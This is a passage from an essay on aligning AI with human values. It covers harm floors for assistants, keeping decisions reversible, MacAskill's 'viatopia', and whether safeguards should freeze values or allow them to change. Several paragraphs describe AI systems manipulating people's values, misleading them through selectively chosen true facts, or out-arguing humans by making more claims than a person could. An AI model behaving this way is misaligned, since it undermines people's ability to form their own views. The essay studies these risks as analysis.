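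The floor may also be too low to prevent some of the problems that motivate it. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF's estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. Hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a system could give parents there truthful, legal advice on it. Requiring competence doesn't clearly rule this out, because competence is judged against the user's goal, and the parent's goal may be obedience. Forbidding such advice would require another standard, such as not harming children.

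In other cases, the floor could protect an injustice. A woman escaping from slavery might ask an assistant to forge papers, but Kazeev and Phan don't want AI to fabricate evidence. They say supporting the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute. They also want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it. This would help correct a bad floor, but anyone able to win such a challenge could also use the process to weaken a good one.

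### Keeping options open

When an AI system can't reliably predict what people will want, it can avoid decisions they couldn't undo. Yudkowsky thought that where humanity's course is unpredictable, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. He preferred starting with one procedure for everybody to acting on each person's extrapolated wishes separately, partly because people could later switch from the first approach to the second but not back.

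Suppose the town can either sell a park or lease it out. Selling is worth 100 to residents, but if the next generation wants the park back, the loss is worth 200. Leasing is worth 70, and ending the lease costs 10. If the chance that the next generation will want the park is 40 per cent, selling is worth 20 on average and leasing 66. If the chance is 5 per cent, selling is worth 90 and leasing 69.5. Leasing is better whenever the chance is above about 16 per cent, so the town can decide whether to lease without a precise forecast.

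Reversible decisions help only if someone checks whether people still want them. The town could ask residents every five years, without assuming that the existing arrangement should continue. This protects against lock-in and against a system that relies on an outdated picture of people's values, a problem adaptive assistants also try to correct. It protects much less against amplification, because residents will approve of whatever the system has taught them to like. To detect that change, the town would also need a comparison group and a record of residents' earlier answers.

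In 2026, MacAskill applied the same idea to civilisation as a whole. He proposed aiming for "viatopia", a state of society that puts people in a good position to reach a very good future. Unlike a utopia, it doesn't require anyone to know what that future will be. In his sketch, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish, a wide range of futures remains possible, and people make major decisions through careful reflection.

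People who disagree about the ideal society could agree on much of this, and it doesn't rely on anyone's long extrapolation. But nobody has seen such a society, and the idea involves value judgements, such as how much room to give people who want to suppress other outlooks. Somebody also has to stop people from closing off options, and whoever has that much power could use it to lock in their own views. Even if a viatopia lasted, reflection might lead its members to different values, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

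Waiting can also harm people. If the pond stays open for another year while residents think about it, they can still close it later, but that won't undo the harm to a child who has fallen ill from the water.

### Freezing mistakes or admitting manipulation

A safeguard that prevents people's values from changing also preserves their errors. But if the safeguard allows any change that people accept, an AI system that can change their minds can bypass it.

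The best argument for firm safeguards is that people who keep a mistaken value can still correct it later, provided they keep the ability to learn and argue, whereas people whose values a system has rewritten may see nothing to correct. The safeguards could also be temporary, lasting only until people have better ways to tell persuasion from manipulation.

Defenders of openness can answer that the people who suffer from present values often have the least say in them. Enslaved people, for example, suffered far more from delays in abolition than slaveholders did. Societies have also corrected many of their mistakes because enforcement was imperfect. People hid escaped slaves, and reformers printed banned pamphlets. An AI system that perfectly enforced a society's values could remove those opportunities, and later generations might then never develop the views they would need to recognise the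 mistake.

Yudkowsky tested his own precautions by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future, and then trying to follow that advice himself. The same test can be applied to two imaginary towns. The residents of a slaveholding town would make property, including slaves, one of the protections their AI system must always uphold, so an outsider would urge them to leave some way of discovering that they were wrong. If a town had no slavery but its AI system belonged to slave traders, an outsider would want the residents' values to be very hard to change. Both towns think their own values are sound, so neither can choose the right safeguards just by examining itself.

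How strict a safeguard should be depends partly on how common manipulation is. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90 per cent of manipulated changes in values but also 40 per cent of legitimate ones. Suppose also that blocking a legitimate change does one unit of harm and letting a manipulated one through does ten. If 50 of every 100 changes are manipulated, the safeguard reduces total harm from 500 units to 70. If only 5 are manipulated, it reduces harm from 50 units to 43, and a safeguard that blocked half of the legitimate changes would do more harm than good. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities, and the proportion of manipulated changes could rise quickly as AI systems become more persuasive.

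The conflict is less severe for rules about how a system may influence people than for rules about what people may value. If the system is forbidden to lie to residents, hide its purpose or prevent them from hearing other views, residents can still come to oppose lawns or slavery. A rule that the parks must always have lawns protects residents from manipulation about lawns, but only because their later opinions can't change the parks.

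Rules about influence also have gaps. A system can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, and the AI persuaders that beat champion debaters won largely by making more claims than a human could. Honest conversation also leaves some bad values unchanged. A slaveholder who has heard every argument and still wants to keep his slaves has broken none of these rules, and the people he enslaves need protection that doesn't depend on persuading him.
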